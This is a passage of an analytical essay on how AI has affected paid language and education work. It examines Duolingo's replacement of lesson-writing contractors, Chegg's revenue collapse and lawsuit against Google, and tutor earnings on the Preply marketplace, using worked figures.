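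Speech translation has already spread where mistakes do little harm. Apple added live translation to its AirPods earphones in September 2025, and in December Google began testing a similar feature that works with any headphones, with plans to bring it to iPhones and more countries in 2026. A tourist who uses such a feature to order dinner would not have hired an interpreter. The effect on paid work should appear first in business calls, trade fairs and routine appointments that telephone interpreters now handle.

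*Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* ("What are translators and interpreters still needed for in the age of AI?") collects 14 responses from bodies including Finland's police language services, the board that registers legal interpreters, the defense forces' language center and the Commission's translation department. The respondents call human translators and interpreters indispensable. Their concerns include citizens' rights, data security, access to interpreting in exceptional circumstances, and whether language models can develop new terminology. Most of them provide, train or represent human linguists, so their agreement is unsurprising, and they do not report how many hours of interpreting their services bought. The data-security objection would be much weaker if a police force ran the software on its own computers.

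A shortage of interpreters limits interpreting in the European Parliament more than software does. The Journal's *MEP urges reversal of Irish language sidelining in EU Parliament*, from March 2026, describes pressure to end an exemption that leaves some Irish speeches without interpretation. Parliament needs three Irish interpreters to cover a plenary sitting and has struggled to find them. The exemption runs until 2029, according to The Journal (2024). If Parliament used speech translation until then, no working interpreter would lose a job, but Parliament would have less reason to fill the posts later.

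### The closure of Monterey's graduate programs

Middlebury College announced in August 2025 that it would end the in-person graduate programs at its institute in Monterey, California, by mid-2027. The institute is one of the best-known American schools for conference interpreters and translators, and the decision could easily be read as a sign that AI has made the training pointless.

Middlebury gave financial reasons for closing the institute. Enrollment had fallen for years, and the institute accounted for a large part of the college's budget deficit. The closure also covers programs in subjects such as nuclear nonproliferation and environmental policy, which machine translation does not threaten. Fear of AI may have reduced applications to the language programs, but so may high fees, fewer international students and the poor prospects for government jobs in 2025.

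Whatever the cause, the profession will have fewer places to train new translators. Canadian translation degrees must include a work placement to count toward certification. In Bowker and Rodrigues' survey, AI had made 13 of the 48 respondents who could supervise a placement unwilling to do so, and another 10 less willing. With fewer simple texts to hand over, a supervisor gains less from a beginner's help. Canadian translation programs are also attracting fewer students.

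## Duolingo and its contractors

Translators and bilingual writers also found paid work with language-learning apps. Duolingo, the most popular, began using AI to write its lessons in 2023 and soon needed fewer contractors. Business on the freelance platforms was slowing after the pandemic boom by then, but Duolingo was still growing. The Washington Post's *Some Duolingo Workers Were Fired in Favor of AI* (2024) puts Duolingo's monthly users at 83.1 million in September 2023, nearly 50% more than a year earlier, so a slump in demand can't explain why the company had less work for its writers.

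### How Duolingo made a lesson

A post on Duolingo's blog divides the older process into four stages. Curriculum designers planned what each lesson would teach. Content developers then wrote the sentences and dialogues, translated them and listed the answers that the app should accept. For a Spanish sentence meaning "My horse likes TV", the list also had to include "television". In the last two stages, software turned the sentences into exercises, for example by blanking out a word, and chose which ones each learner would see.

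At this point, software complemented the writers' work. It helped them list alternative translations and could turn one sentence they wrote into many exercises.

In 2023 Duolingo switched to a large language model for first drafts of its exercises. Another company post explains the method. A learning designer, a teaching specialist at the company, fills in a template requesting, for example, an exercise under 75 characters that uses the word *visitar* and two past tenses. The model returns ten candidates within seconds. The designer picks three and edits any that sound stilted.

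If a person needs ten minutes to write and polish one sentence, three sentences take half an hour. Reading ten drafts and correcting the best three might take 11 minutes. With these invented times, about one and a half people could do the work of a team of four (4 × 11 ÷ 30), and Duolingo would have to order about 2.7 times as many sentences to keep all four busy.

The remaining human work is mostly review, because a draft can follow every rule in the template and still be unnatural or wrong, and it takes someone who knows the language to notice. Post-editors do much the same work for translation agencies, but they have to repair the draft of a particular text. A lesson reviewer can discard a bad sentence, since any three good sentences on the lesson's theme will do.

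### The cuts of 2023 and 2024

One contractor told The Washington Post that Duolingo began testing AI internally at the start of 2023 and did not tell its contractors at first. Benjamin Costello, who wrote for the Russian-language team, said the company had initially assured workers that AI would not replace them. In June it announced that AI was creating lesson sentences. In August it ended contracts on less popular courses, such as English for Russian speakers, and Costello lost his work. A larger round of cuts in December reached Spanish and Japanese.

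Duolingo confirmed that it had cut about 10% of its contractors at the end of 2023, but would not say how many people that was. A spokesperson attributed part of the cut to AI. However, Doerrer reported for the trade magazine Campaign that Manu Orssaud, the chief marketing officer, said it was "not directly related" to AI. Orssaud described contractors as people who do a specific job until it is complete.

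Orssaud's account fits badly with what contractors described. A five-year contractor wrote on Reddit that Duolingo had dropped two members of a four-person team and kept the other two to review AI translations. If the team's job had been complete, there would have been no translations left to review. The post was anonymous, but a worker still at Duolingo also told The Washington Post that the remaining contractors were reviewing AI output.

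A 10% cut in Duolingo's contractors could include half of one team. If Duolingo had 500 contractors and 100 of them wrote or translated lessons, ending 50 of those 100 contracts would cut the total by 10% and the group that AI affected by 50%. These numbers are hypothetical because the real ones are not public.

The journalist Brian Merchant later reported a second round of cuts in October 2024. According to a TechCrunch article that the forum user underline960 reposted, a former contractor told him that AI had replaced the translators first and then the writers. Aftermath's *I Didn't Think It Was Possible, But They're Making Duolingo Worse* reports that Merchant put the total at up to 100 people. If that total covers everyone who lost work, the 10% cut in late 2023 affected at most 100 people, and Duolingo had at most about 1,000 contractors before it.

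Nobody has published what these contractors earned, so any figure for their lost income is a guess. If 100 of them worked 20 hours a week for 50 weeks at $25 an hour, Duolingo paid them $2.5 million a year, less than half a percent of the $528 million it hoped to take in for 2023. Costello believed that the company wanted to save money, but on these assumptions the gain in speed would have mattered much more than the savings.

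### Software that checks the software

By 2025 Duolingo was automating part of the review as well. Cheong's *How we used AI to speed up content production by 5X* (2025) reports that writing the sentences for a course by hand had taken about 600 hours. If the fivefold speedup in the title applied to all of those hours, 120 would remain. Neowin's *Duolingo's AI content push backfires; an entire course loses key words* describes a new system, intended partly to reduce manual editing, in which a model generates candidate sentences from a teaching plan, a second step labels each one for qualities such as grammar and logic, and a third selects those that meet the requirements.

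Duolingo took automation furthest with DuoRadio, its short audio shows for listening practice. People had written, voiced and edited the episodes, taking nearly a year to make 300. According to Duolingo, its first attempts to automate this work failed. Scripts that a model wrote from scratch and machine translations of existing English episodes both needed so much correction that they saved little time.

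The team then gave the model sentences that Duolingo's learning designers had written for the lessons. This improved the scripts. The team also had the model write more scripts than needed and used further AI prompts to discard the weak ones. Synthetic voices replaced the actors.

Discarding drafts works because they cost almost nothing to produce. Suppose half of the scripts are good, and the filter passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Of every 100 scripts, 45 good and 5 bad ones get through, so 90% of the published episodes are good. If a stricter filter passed only 60% of the good scripts and 2% of the bad ones, 30 good scripts and one bad one would get through, and about 97% of the episodes would be good. The company would discard 20 good scripts, which would be wasteful if it had paid a person to write them.

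DuoRadio grew from 300 episodes to more than 15,000 in under two quarters, and Duolingo reports a 99% cost saving. If that saving is per episode, 15,000 episodes cost half as much as the original 300 (50 × 0.01 = 0.5). According to slides for a 2025 talk at Airflow Summit, a software conference, making an episode took zero minutes of human involvement, although learning designers still wrote the source material and refined the filters.

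In April 2025 Duolingo announced 148 new courses, which it had made in less than a year (Duolingo 2025). The first 100 had taken about 12 years, and at that pace another 148 would have taken almost 18. The number overstates the amount of original material, because the company built one base course for each of seven languages, such as Japanese, and adapted it for speakers of its 28 interface languages. The new courses mainly cover beginner levels. Much of the adapting must be translation, which contractors used to do.

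Still, most of this output did not replace paid work. At 600 hours each, writing the sentences for 148 courses by hand would take 88,800 hours, or more than 40 years for one full-time writer. Duolingo had never paid for that much writing. Eight new courses a year needed about 5,000 hours of sentence writing, enough for two or three full-time writers. Most of the contractors who lost work had therefore probably been extending and correcting existing courses, or working only a few hours a week. The estimate is rough because the 600 hours cover only the sentences, and Duolingo's director of learning design said a whole course used to take a small team years.

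### The "AI-first" memo

In late April 2025, Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's co-founder and chief executive, sent employees a memo saying that the company would be "AI-first", and posted it on LinkedIn (extracts in Willison 2025). "We'll gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle," he wrote. He said that replacing the slow manual process for creating content was one of the company's best recent decisions. Teams would get new positions only if they could not automate more of their work, and managers would consider AI use in hiring and performance reviews.

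The memo is stronger evidence that AI replaced contractors than anything the company had said in 2024, because von Ahn was describing his own policy, though he was not neutral. Duolingo had a reason to play down the role of AI in January 2024, when it was answering reporters' questions about people who had lost work, but by 2025 it had a reason to exaggerate that role. Ivanova (2025), in *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments*, observes that "AI-first" appeals much more to investors and managers than to most other people.

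The public reaction was hostile. Commenters attacked AI under every recent post on Duolingo's popular TikTok and Instagram accounts. Von Ahn made things worse by predicting on a podcast that AI would teach better than human teachers and that schools would survive because parents "still need childcare". The company put him in a TikTok video to explain himself. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that the backlash had surprised him.

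He qualified the memo twice. On 22 May he wrote on LinkedIn that he did not see AI as replacing what employees do, and that Duolingo was hiring at the same speed as before. In August he told the New York Times that he had not given enough context (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*). He said Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees and did not plan to, and that the number of contractors had always gone up and down with the company's needs. He did not withdraw the sentence about contractors in either statement.

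### Two counts of the same workforce

Von Ahn's claim and the contractors' accounts can both be true, because he was speaking of full-time employees. Dropping a contractor does not count as a layoff or change the headcount.

Duolingo's number of employees has kept growing. It had more than 700 in January 2024. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US regulators, lists more than 900 at the end of 2025, including more than 430 engineers. That is growth of about 13% a year in total employees, and the company expects the total to keep rising.

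Counting contractors could reverse the trend, depending on how many there were. The employee numbers in this table are approximate, and the contractor numbers are invented.

| | January 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 700 | 900 | +29% |
| Contractors | 500 | 200 | −60% |
| Everyone who works for the company | 1,200 | 1,100 | −8% |

The total would have fallen only if Duolingo had dropped more than 200 contractors between those dates. If Merchant's figure of up to 100 is close, Duolingo now pays more people than it did before it used AI to write lessons. That is little help to former contractors, since nearly half of the employees are engineers and a Russian translator can't easily apply for their jobs. The company said it tried to find another role for every contractor, but Costello and a second worker, who lost their contract in December, told The Washington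 Post that it had offered them nothing.

The memo's hiring rule could also reduce employment without layoffs, much as US employers added fewer translator jobs than they otherwise would have as Google Translate spread. Von Ahn expects each person to accomplish more, but does not expect Duolingo to have fewer people.

### Whether the lessons got worse

In a part of the memo quoted by Aftermath, von Ahn wrote that Duolingo would rather move fast and "take occasional small hits on quality" than miss its chance.

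Costello noticed a decline when he went back to the course he had worked on and found "tons and tons of errors". A contractor whose job had shifted from writing lessons to training the AI told Merchant that its output was boring and that it made mistakes even on easy points. An Aftermath writer learning Irish with the app often couldn't tell which words its synthetic voice was pronouncing. Neowin reported that one course had lost key vocabulary. Former contractors may be inclined to judge the new lessons harshly, and none of these critics compared the error rate with that of the older, human-written lessons, which also contained mistakes.

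Duolingo's annual report cites an internal study in which learners who completed five sections of a course did about as well as students after five university semesters. Retention reached a record 84% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo*. But retention measures whether people keep using the app, and beginners can't tell when a Japanese sentence is unnatural, so they could practice with worse sentences for years without noticing.

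A fair test would have teachers mark random samples of sentences from 2022 and 2026 without knowing the year of each. Neither the company nor its critics cite such a test, so the size of any decline is unknown. Even a low error rate could matter at this scale. In the example of the stricter filter, about 3% of episodes were bad, and at that rate almost 500 of DuoRadio's 15,000 episodes would be bad.

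### Growth since the memo

Duolingo kept growing despite the backlash. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $309 million, up 13.7% from a year earlier, and 64.9 million daily users, up 29%. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from a Game Industry Library summary, and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Pulse 2.0.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
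|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 50.5 million | 58.7 million | 64.9 million |
| Growth over a year | 36% | 23% | 29% |
| Revenue | $271.7 million | $298.5 million | $309 million |
| Growth over a year | 41% | 18% | 13.7% |
| Revenue per daily user | $5.38 | $5.09 | $4.76 |

Duolingo's revenue can rise while the company buys less writing and translation from people, because most of the revenue comes from subscriptions to the whole app, and a sentence costs the same to write however many people practice with it. A translation agency, by contrast, needs more words translated to earn more.

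User growth slowed between the two summers, and some of the memo's critics may have left, but the data can't separate them from people who left for other reasons. User growth has since picked up for two quarters in a row, according to *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026). Revenue growth has continued to slow. Revenue per daily user fell by about 11.5% in a year, partly because von Ahn has chosen to put teaching quality and user growth first. Operating income fell by 39%, to $24.2 million, though an $11.4 million provision for staff bonuses accounts for roughly three quarters of the drop.

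Duolingo may also be losing customers to AI. Its annual report lists cheap new competitors that use generative AI as a risk. It also lists earphones and other devices that translate speech, because people who can get by without learning a language may lose interest in doing so. Employers' falling demand for language skills would give people even less reason to learn.

Duolingo is withdrawing Max, the expensive subscription it launched in 2023 to sell its AI features. It is making Video Call, in which learners practice conversation with an AI character, available to all subscribers to its cheaper Super plan. Some of these subscribers might otherwise have paid a human tutor for that practice.

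## Chegg and paid homework help

Duolingo kept its customers while using AI to write lessons with fewer contractors. Chegg, an American company that sold students answers to homework questions, also replaced paid writers with AI, but its customers could get much the same answers from a free chatbot. Its quarterly revenue fell by about two thirds in two years. Google's search pages and the end of the pandemic boom also contributed to the fall. Chegg's layoff figures do not include the freelance experts who wrote its answers.

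### What students paid for

Chegg started out renting textbooks, but its main product later became Chegg Study, a monthly subscription to a library of worked answers. A student stuck on a chemistry problem would typically type it into Google, find a Chegg page that showed the question but hid the solution, and subscribe to see it. If the library did not have the question, a subscriber could post it, and a freelance expert would write a step-by-step answer that Chegg then added to the library.

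This was profitable because many courses assigned the same textbook problems year after year. If Chegg paid an expert $3 for an answer and 30 subscribers eventually looked it up, the answer cost 10 cents per reader, and each additional reader cost almost nothing. Chegg reported having more than a hundred million pieces of learning content in its annual report for 2025.

A chatbot does nearly all of this for free. It answers in seconds, handles problems whose numbers the professor has changed, and explains a step again if the student asks. In the last quarter of 2024, Chegg's 3.6 million subscribers paid it $128.5 million, or about $12 a month each. For many students, that was a lot to pay for something only slightly better than a free tool.

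Few of the protections that interpreters or book translators have apply to homework help. Only the student has to be satisfied, a wrong answer usually loses a few marks, and no law requires a qualified human. Trying an AI tool instead takes a minute, and a monthly subscription is a small commitment. Some customers only wanted something to copy, so they gained little from knowing that an expert wrote it. In January 2021, Forbes reported that most of the 52 Chegg Study users it interviewed said they used it to cheat.

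Accuracy was the best argument for paying for homework help. Chegg (2025) cited its survey of nearly 12,000 undergraduates in 15 countries, in which 53% of those who had used generative AI were concerned about incorrect information, and separate research of its own in which at least 82% of US college students wanted more than ChatGPT offered. Chegg had a product to sell, and these figures record only what students said. In the same release, Chegg reported that its subscribers had fallen by 21% in a year. Students can worry about errors and still use a free chatbot, and each new generation of chatbots has made fewer errors on coursework.

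### From the first warning to job-skills courses

On 1 May 2023, Dan Rosensweig, Chegg's chief executive, told investors that students' interest in ChatGPT had jumped since March and was slowing growth in new customers. The company's shares lost almost half their value the next day. Rosensweig later called himself the "poster child" for the shock of AI (Lutz, 2025, *Chegg's CEO once said he's the 'poster child' for AI shock*).

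Chegg had already responded in April 2023 by announcing a partnership with OpenAI to build GPT-4 into its products. It began releasing the new version that September and later added models from other companies. According to its annual report, the new product attracted fewer students than the company had expected. Students could use similar models for free elsewhere, so Chegg had to persuade them that its library and answer checking were worth paying for. In early 2025 it tried selling the checking directly with Solution Scout, a tool that showed several chatbots' answers beside Chegg's own.

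The staff cuts followed the fall in revenue.

| Date | Employees cut | Share of staff at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, in two rounds | more than 700 | not given as a total |
| May 2025 | about 250 | 22% |
| October 2025 | 388 | 45% |

The two cuts in 2025 totaled about 640 people, which Chegg puts at 56% of its workforce. The first cut was 22% of staff and the second was 45% of those remaining, which left about 43% of the original employees (0.78 × 0.55 = 0.43). At the end of 2025, Chegg had 595 employees, 411 of them outside the United States, and had closed its American offices.

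Most of these people lost their jobs because students stopped subscribing, not because a model had learned to do their work. Chegg's employees included engineers, marketers and managers, and the company could no longer afford as many of them. AI also contributed directly. Chegg (2026) says it has restructured its workforce to be "AI-first" and credits AI with some of the savings that nearly halved its operating expenses in a year. The company does not separate the jobs it cut because AI could do the work from those it cut because revenue had fallen.

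In February 2025 Chegg began considering a sale and other options. It ended the search that October without a sale, and Rosensweig, who had stepped down in 2024, returned as chief executive. He split the company in two. Academic Services contains the homework products, which Chegg now calls "legacy" and runs to generate cash. Chegg Skilling, which is intended mainly for employers, sells courses in subjects such as AI, coding and cybersecurity, along with Busuu, a language-learning app that Chegg bought in 2022.

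When Chegg reported its results for the third quarter of 2025, Rosensweig said he expected the skills business to keep growing by at least 10% a year. It grew by 2% in the second quarter of 2026 and shrank by 6% in the third. Even rapid growth would not soon have replaced the $235 million of revenue that Academic Services lost in 2025, which was more than three times what Chegg Skilling took in that year.

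The plan has since changed again. According to StockStory's *Chegg's (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026), Rosensweig now wants to turn Chegg into "an employability company" that helps students find internships and jobs. Its software is meant to tailor résumés, write cover letters and submit applications. More than 100,000 people had visited its new internship site by early November, but that figure does not measure sales. StockStory put Chegg's market value at $74 million, whereas Forbes had described it as a $12 billion company in January 2021.

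### How fast the revenue fell

Chegg's revenue for July to September was $136.6 million in 2024, $77.7 million in 2025 and $46.5 million in 2026. Comparing the same quarter each year avoids confusing a trend with the summer holidays. With the formula for the annual rate of decline:

(46.5 ÷ 136.6)^(1/2) − 1 = 0.583 − 1 = −41.7%

Revenue that shrinks by about 42% a year halves every 15 months. The decline shows no sign yet of ending. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) gives a forecast whose midpoint is about 46% below revenue in the same quarter of 2025.

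The total understates what happened to homework help because it includes the skills business. Chegg's accounts separate the two:

| Revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic Services | $639.5 million | $543.6 million (−15%) | $308.3 million (−43%) |
| Chegg Skilling | $76.8 million | $74.0 million (−4%) | $68.7 million (−7%) |
| Total | $716.3 million | $617.6 million (−14%) | $376.9 million (−39%) |

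Chegg's Academic Services business took in $30.0 million in the third quarter of 2026, half of the $60.2 million it took in a year earlier. The second-quarter decline was steeper, at about 61%, from about $88 million in 2025 to $34.3 million in 2026. The $88 million is Chegg's total of $105 million for the second quarter of 2025 minus the skills business.

Almost all of Chegg's revenue decline in 2025 came from subscriptions, which brought in $223.8 million less than in 2024. Advertising revenue fell by $18.0 million because fewer visitors saw the ads.

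Chegg's subscriber counts also fell for as long as the company featured them. In 2024, 6.6 million people subscribed at some point, down 14%. In the last quarter alone there were 3.6 million subscribers, down 21%. The annual count is higher because many students subscribe for a single term. Both counts include Busuu's subscribers, so the number of homework customers was lower. The headline figures for the third quarter of 2025 no longer included a subscriber count.

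Revenue gives a rough idea of the number of homework subscribers since then. If each still brought in about $36 per quarter, quarterly revenue of $30.0 million would mean about 840,000 subscribers. The true number could be higher, since many students sign up only in September, or lower, since some of the revenue comes from advertising.

Chegg says that the students who do subscribe tend to stay, and that its monthly retention was "very strong" in the spring of 2026. Good retention and collapsing revenue are compatible. Let *r* be the share of subscribers who stay from one month to the next and *N* the number who join each month. The number of subscribers settles at

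N ÷ (1 − r)

In an invented example, a service that keeps 80% of its subscribers each month and adds 200,000 new ones levels off at one million subscribers. If only 100,000 join each month, the total falls to about 631,000 after six months and 534,000 after a year, and eventually approaches 500,000. Revenue nearly halves even though existing subscribers are no more likely to leave.

This fits Chegg's business. It constantly has to replace customers who graduate, so a change in new students' habits affects it within a year. A student who started college in 2025 may have used a chatbot for most of high school and never considered paying for answers. Retention may also slightly overstate how much customers value the product. In 2025 Chegg paid $7.5 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it made subscriptions hard to cancel.

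### Chatbots, Google and the end of the pandemic boom

Chegg was in trouble before ChatGPT was released. Its revenue had risen from $411 million in 2019 to $776 million in 2021, while colleges taught online. In November 2021 it warned of a slowdown, and its shares lost about half their value in a day. Revenue fell slightly in 2022. Some of the 2023 decline would therefore probably have happened without AI.

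Chegg's revenue has fallen much further than a return to its level before the boom. Revenue in 2025 was below that of 2019, even though Chegg had since bought Busuu. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, annual revenue would be $186 million, less than half the 2019 total.

Enrollment has fallen far too slowly to be the main cause of Chegg's decline, though the company's annual report also lists falling enrollment as a risk. The report says the number of American undergraduates has dropped by about 2.8 million since 2010. That is about 1% a year from a base of roughly 18 million.

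People in general kept paying to learn online. Busuu's revenue grew by 9% in 2024, while Chegg's Academic Services shrank by 15%, and Duolingo grew much faster than Busuu. Busuu is a useful comparison because Chegg owned both businesses and they faced the same economy. But it is a loose control group, because learning a language takes months of practice, while a student with a problem set needs answers quickly.

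That leaves two forms of AI. Students could go straight to a chatbot, or search Google as before and find the answer on the results page. Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written answers placed above the ordinary links, in the United States in May 2024 and expanded them that August. Chegg had relied on those links to bring in new customers cheaply.

The timing supports Chegg's complaint about Google. Visits by non-subscribers were down 8% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2024 and 49% in January 2025. Nathan Schultz, then chief executive, said Chegg would not have needed to consider selling itself if Google had not launched AI Overviews.

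A rough estimate of Google's effect assumes that Academic Services revenue would otherwise have fallen by 15% again in 2025, to $462 million. Actual revenue was $154 million lower, and that gap is about two thirds of the year's total fall of $235 million. Attributing the whole gap to Google would probably overstate Chegg's case, because free chatbots also improved and gained users in 2025. But the 15% fall in 2024 already includes several months of AI Overviews, so the decline without them may have been slower.

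Chegg's traffic figures cannot show whether AI Overviews or ChatGPT caused the decline, because students who open ChatGPT instead of Google disappear from them too. Better evidence would compare how often Chegg's pages appeared in Google's results with how often people clicked on them. If the pages appeared as often as before but drew fewer clicks, AI Overviews would be the likely cause. If they appeared less often, either students had stopped searching or Google had ranked the pages lower. Chegg says in its annual report that its rankings have declined, which could also have reduced its traffic and need not be connected to AI answers.

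A homework site that depended less on Google than Chegg did should have lost fewer customers to AI Overviews, so Chegg's rivals could have served as a comparison. But of the main competitors Chegg names for Chegg Study, Course Hero, Quizlet and Brainly are private companies that do not publish accounts like Chegg's, and Khan Academy is a nonprofit that gives its lessons away. These rivals also depend less on paid writers. Students answer each other's questions on Brainly, make flashcards on Quizlet and upload their notes to Course Hero, although Course Hero also has paid tutors. A collapse at one of them would put fewer freelancers out of work than Chegg's did.

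Chegg's explanation for its decline has varied with the occasion. In May 2023 Rosensweig blamed ChatGPT, and in February 2025, on the day Chegg sued, Schultz put Google first. The annual report, which must warn investors of every serious risk, names both. By November 2026 Rosensweig was saying AI had "hit our business hard."

Chegg's experts lose work to both chatbots and Google's AI Overviews, because each supplies an answer that Chegg would otherwise have sold. The implications for other trades depend on which did more damage. If chatbots did, anyone who sells short written answers is at risk. If Google did, the risk is greatest for businesses that find their customers through search, and lower for a private tutor whose pupils come by recommendation.

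### The lawsuit against Google

Chegg sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in the federal court in Washington on 24 February 2025. It makes three main arguments:

- **Reciprocal dealing.** Google makes companies supply their content for its AI answers as the price of appearing in search results.
- **Monopoly maintenance.** Google uses its power over search, along with other unfair conduct, to push out companies like Chegg.
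- **Unjust enrichment.** Google profits from Chegg's content without paying for it.

The first argument depends on whether a website has a real choice. A company that blocks Google's crawler, the software that reads pages for the search engine, loses its place in the search results, and few businesses that depend on search traffic could accept that. Google has publicly replied that AI Overviews lead people to search more and help them discover more websites.

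The third argument seems harder to prove for homework than for news. Google cannot report yesterday's court ruling without a source, but a good model can solve a calculus problem without having seen Chegg's solution. Chegg would have to show that Google's answers draw on its pages and that this explains its lost sales.

On 25 July 2025, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. In its annual report, filed in March 2026, Chegg recorded no decision on that request, said the case was in its early stages and declined to predict the outcome. If Chegg wins, it could receive damages and perhaps an order limiting how Google uses other sites' content. Winning would not bring back the students who now start with a chatbot, and any money would go to the company, not to the people who wrote the answers.

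### What happened to the experts

Chegg's experts greatly outnumbered its employees. Forbes reported in 2021 that the company had more than 70,000 experts in India, all freelancers, or about 50 for every employee it laid off in 2024 and 2025. Many probably answered only a few questions a month, so the ratio is a poor measure of full-time jobs, but it shows how many workers the layoff figures leave out.

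Chegg's spending gives the best indication of what they lost. In the last quarter of 2024 the company spent $8.7 million on new content, 56% less than a year earlier, while the number of questions rose by 2%. The earlier figure must have been about $19.8 million. Spending per question therefore fell by 57%:

1 − (0.44 ÷ 1.02) = 0.57

Company revenue fell by 24% over the same period. Some of the remaining $8.7 million presumably paid for AI, so the experts' income from Chegg probably fell by more than 56%. Most of this loss cannot have come from students leaving, because those who stayed were asking slightly more questions than the whole customer base had a year before. Chegg was using software to answer questions, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that AI had cut the cost of creating new content by more than 70%.

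Chegg's experts faced labor substitution both because students switched to chatbots and because Chegg replaced experts with AI. At first, Chegg's own use of AI harmed the experts more.

Faster answers also created new demand. Students asked 66% more questions in 2024 than in 2023, with 14% fewer subscribers, so the average subscriber asked almost twice as many (1.66 ÷ 0.86 = 1.93). Chegg added nearly 26 million solutions to its library in 2024. If each had taken an expert 15 minutes, the total would have been 6.5 million hours, the work of more than 3,000 full-time employees. Chegg would not have paid for all of that, so much of the extra volume did not replace paid work.

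Chegg's total investment in equipment, software and content continued to fall, from $74.9 million in 2024 to $28.1 million in 2025. Chegg aims to cut it by a further 60% in 2026, to about $11 million, which would be 85% below the 2024 level. These totals include other things besides new answers, so they are an upper limit on spending on new answers.

For a while, Chegg still needed experts to check AI output. In its results for the first quarter of 2025, the company mentioned a new scoring guide for quality control, which it introduced while preparing to license its questions and answers to other businesses. Licensing brought in $10.8 million that year. Chegg warns in its annual report that the buyers may use the material to train AI that competes with Chegg. Experts paid by the question presumably had no share in these sales, so even after Chegg stopped sending them work, their old answers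 could earn the company money and help train AI that could replace them.

The same report, dated 9 March 2026, still lists subject matter experts as part of Chegg Study. According to the shutdown notice that MoneyPantry cites, Chegg closed the expert operation nine days later, about two and a half years after it began releasing its AI product.

Chegg spent $14.4 million in the first half of 2026 on severance for employees who lost their jobs. Companies do not normally owe severance to freelancers paid by the question. Chegg's figures do not show how many experts were still working at the end, what they had been earning, or whether they found other work. Some may have moved to live tutoring, where the learner pays for a person's time.

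## Online tutoring marketplaces

Live tutoring has held up far better than paid homework answers. In January 2026 Preply, a marketplace founded in 2012 where learners book self-employed tutors for video lessons, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion, about 16 times Chegg's market value in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Preply raises $150M to enhance human-led language learning with AI* (2026) reports that Preply has more than 100,000 tutors teaching over 90 languages.

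Preply announced that its number of bookable tutors had more than tripled since its previous major funding round. It also said it had become "EBITDA positive" (profitable before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) within the past twelve months, though the profitable period may have lasted only a few months. SiliconANGLE reported that Preply's revenue had tripled in five years, but in its announcement Preply made that claim about the global language-learning market. *Preply*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates the company's 2021 revenue at $50 million.

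Preply's large funding round is weak evidence about human tutoring in general. Axios (2026) noted that venture funding for education technology was still a fraction of its 2021 peak, so Preply was an exception. Investors had also valued Speak, an app for practicing conversation with AI, at $1 billion in December 2024.

### More tutors, less work for each

By August 2026 Preply had more than 150,000 tutors and 800 employees, according to Burleigh (2026), in *The CEO of $1.2 billion learning platform Preply says it all started*. A tutor's income depends on other numbers:

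monthly income = lessons taught × price per lesson × (1 − commission)

Preply's tutors set their own prices. Sacra reports that the company takes 33% of a new tutor's fees and gradually lowers its share to 18% as the tutor teaches more hours. In a hypothetical marketplace with a similar commission, the number of tutors triples while the number of lessons doubles.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
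| Tutors | 10,000 | 30,000 | +200% |
| Lessons a month | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | +100% |
| Price per lesson | $15 | $15 | 0% |
| Average commission | 22% | 25% | |
| Company's monthly revenue | $1.65 million | $3.75 million | +127% |
| Average tutor's monthly income | $585 | $375 | −36% |

The average commission rises because a larger share of tutors are new and pay the higher rate. The company's revenue more than doubles and the average tutor's income falls by over a third, though AI causes none of this. Preply's tutor counts don't show whether this has happened there, because they don't measure how many lessons people buy.

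Wyzant, a large American marketplace, had more than 65,000 tutors, and students booked more than a million lessons in 2021, according to Sacra. That is only about 15 lessons per tutor for the year. Many of the tutors probably taught nobody, so the active ones likely averaged more.

Sacra estimates that Preply tutors earn $18.30 an hour on average. It also estimates that tutors make $117 a month if they teach up to 10 hours a week and $1,416 a month if they teach 40 to 50 hours, which is about $7.30 an hour at 45 hours a week. These figures are hard to reconcile. The $18.30 figure may be the average price on tutors' profiles, or the busiest tutors may charge the least. Most of these estimates seem to date from 2021 or 2022, so they reflect tutors' pay before ChatGPT better than their pay now.

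Preply also keeps the whole price of the first lesson with each new student, so a tutor's average hourly pay depends on how long her students stay. A tutor who charges $20 and pays 33% commission earns nothing for a student's first lesson and $13.40 for each later one.

- A student who takes ten lessons brings her $120.60, or $12.06 a lesson, and Preply keeps 40% of what the student pays.
- A student who takes three lessons brings her $26.80, or $8.93 a lesson, and Preply keeps 55%.

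If students started leaving for a chatbot after a few lessons, the tutor's hourly pay would fall by a quarter while her advertised price stayed the same. Preply would also lose money, but proportionally less.

The independent evidence from Qiao and colleagues' platform study is mildly negative, but it groups language tutors with interpreters, so tutors alone may have done better or worse than the group as a whole.

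### Lesson summaries and homework

Preply's main AI feature, Lesson Insights, runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How Preply combines AI and human tutors to personalize learning* (2026) describes how it works:

1. If the learner consents, Preply records and transcribes the lesson.
2. A few minutes before the end, a model begins analyzing the transcript, so that tutor and student can look at the feedback together.
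3. Both receive a report in their chat, with the topics covered, grammar corrections, new vocabulary, comments on pronunciation and suggested next steps.
4. Preply's exercise software uses the report to write homework for that student.

More than 70% of tutors use the feature. Michelle Garcia Ramos, who teaches Spanish, said she used to spend "hours and hours" preparing classes and writing homework, and now spends less than half that time. OpenAI sells the models and Preply sells the lessons, so both had a commercial interest in quoting a satisfied tutor.

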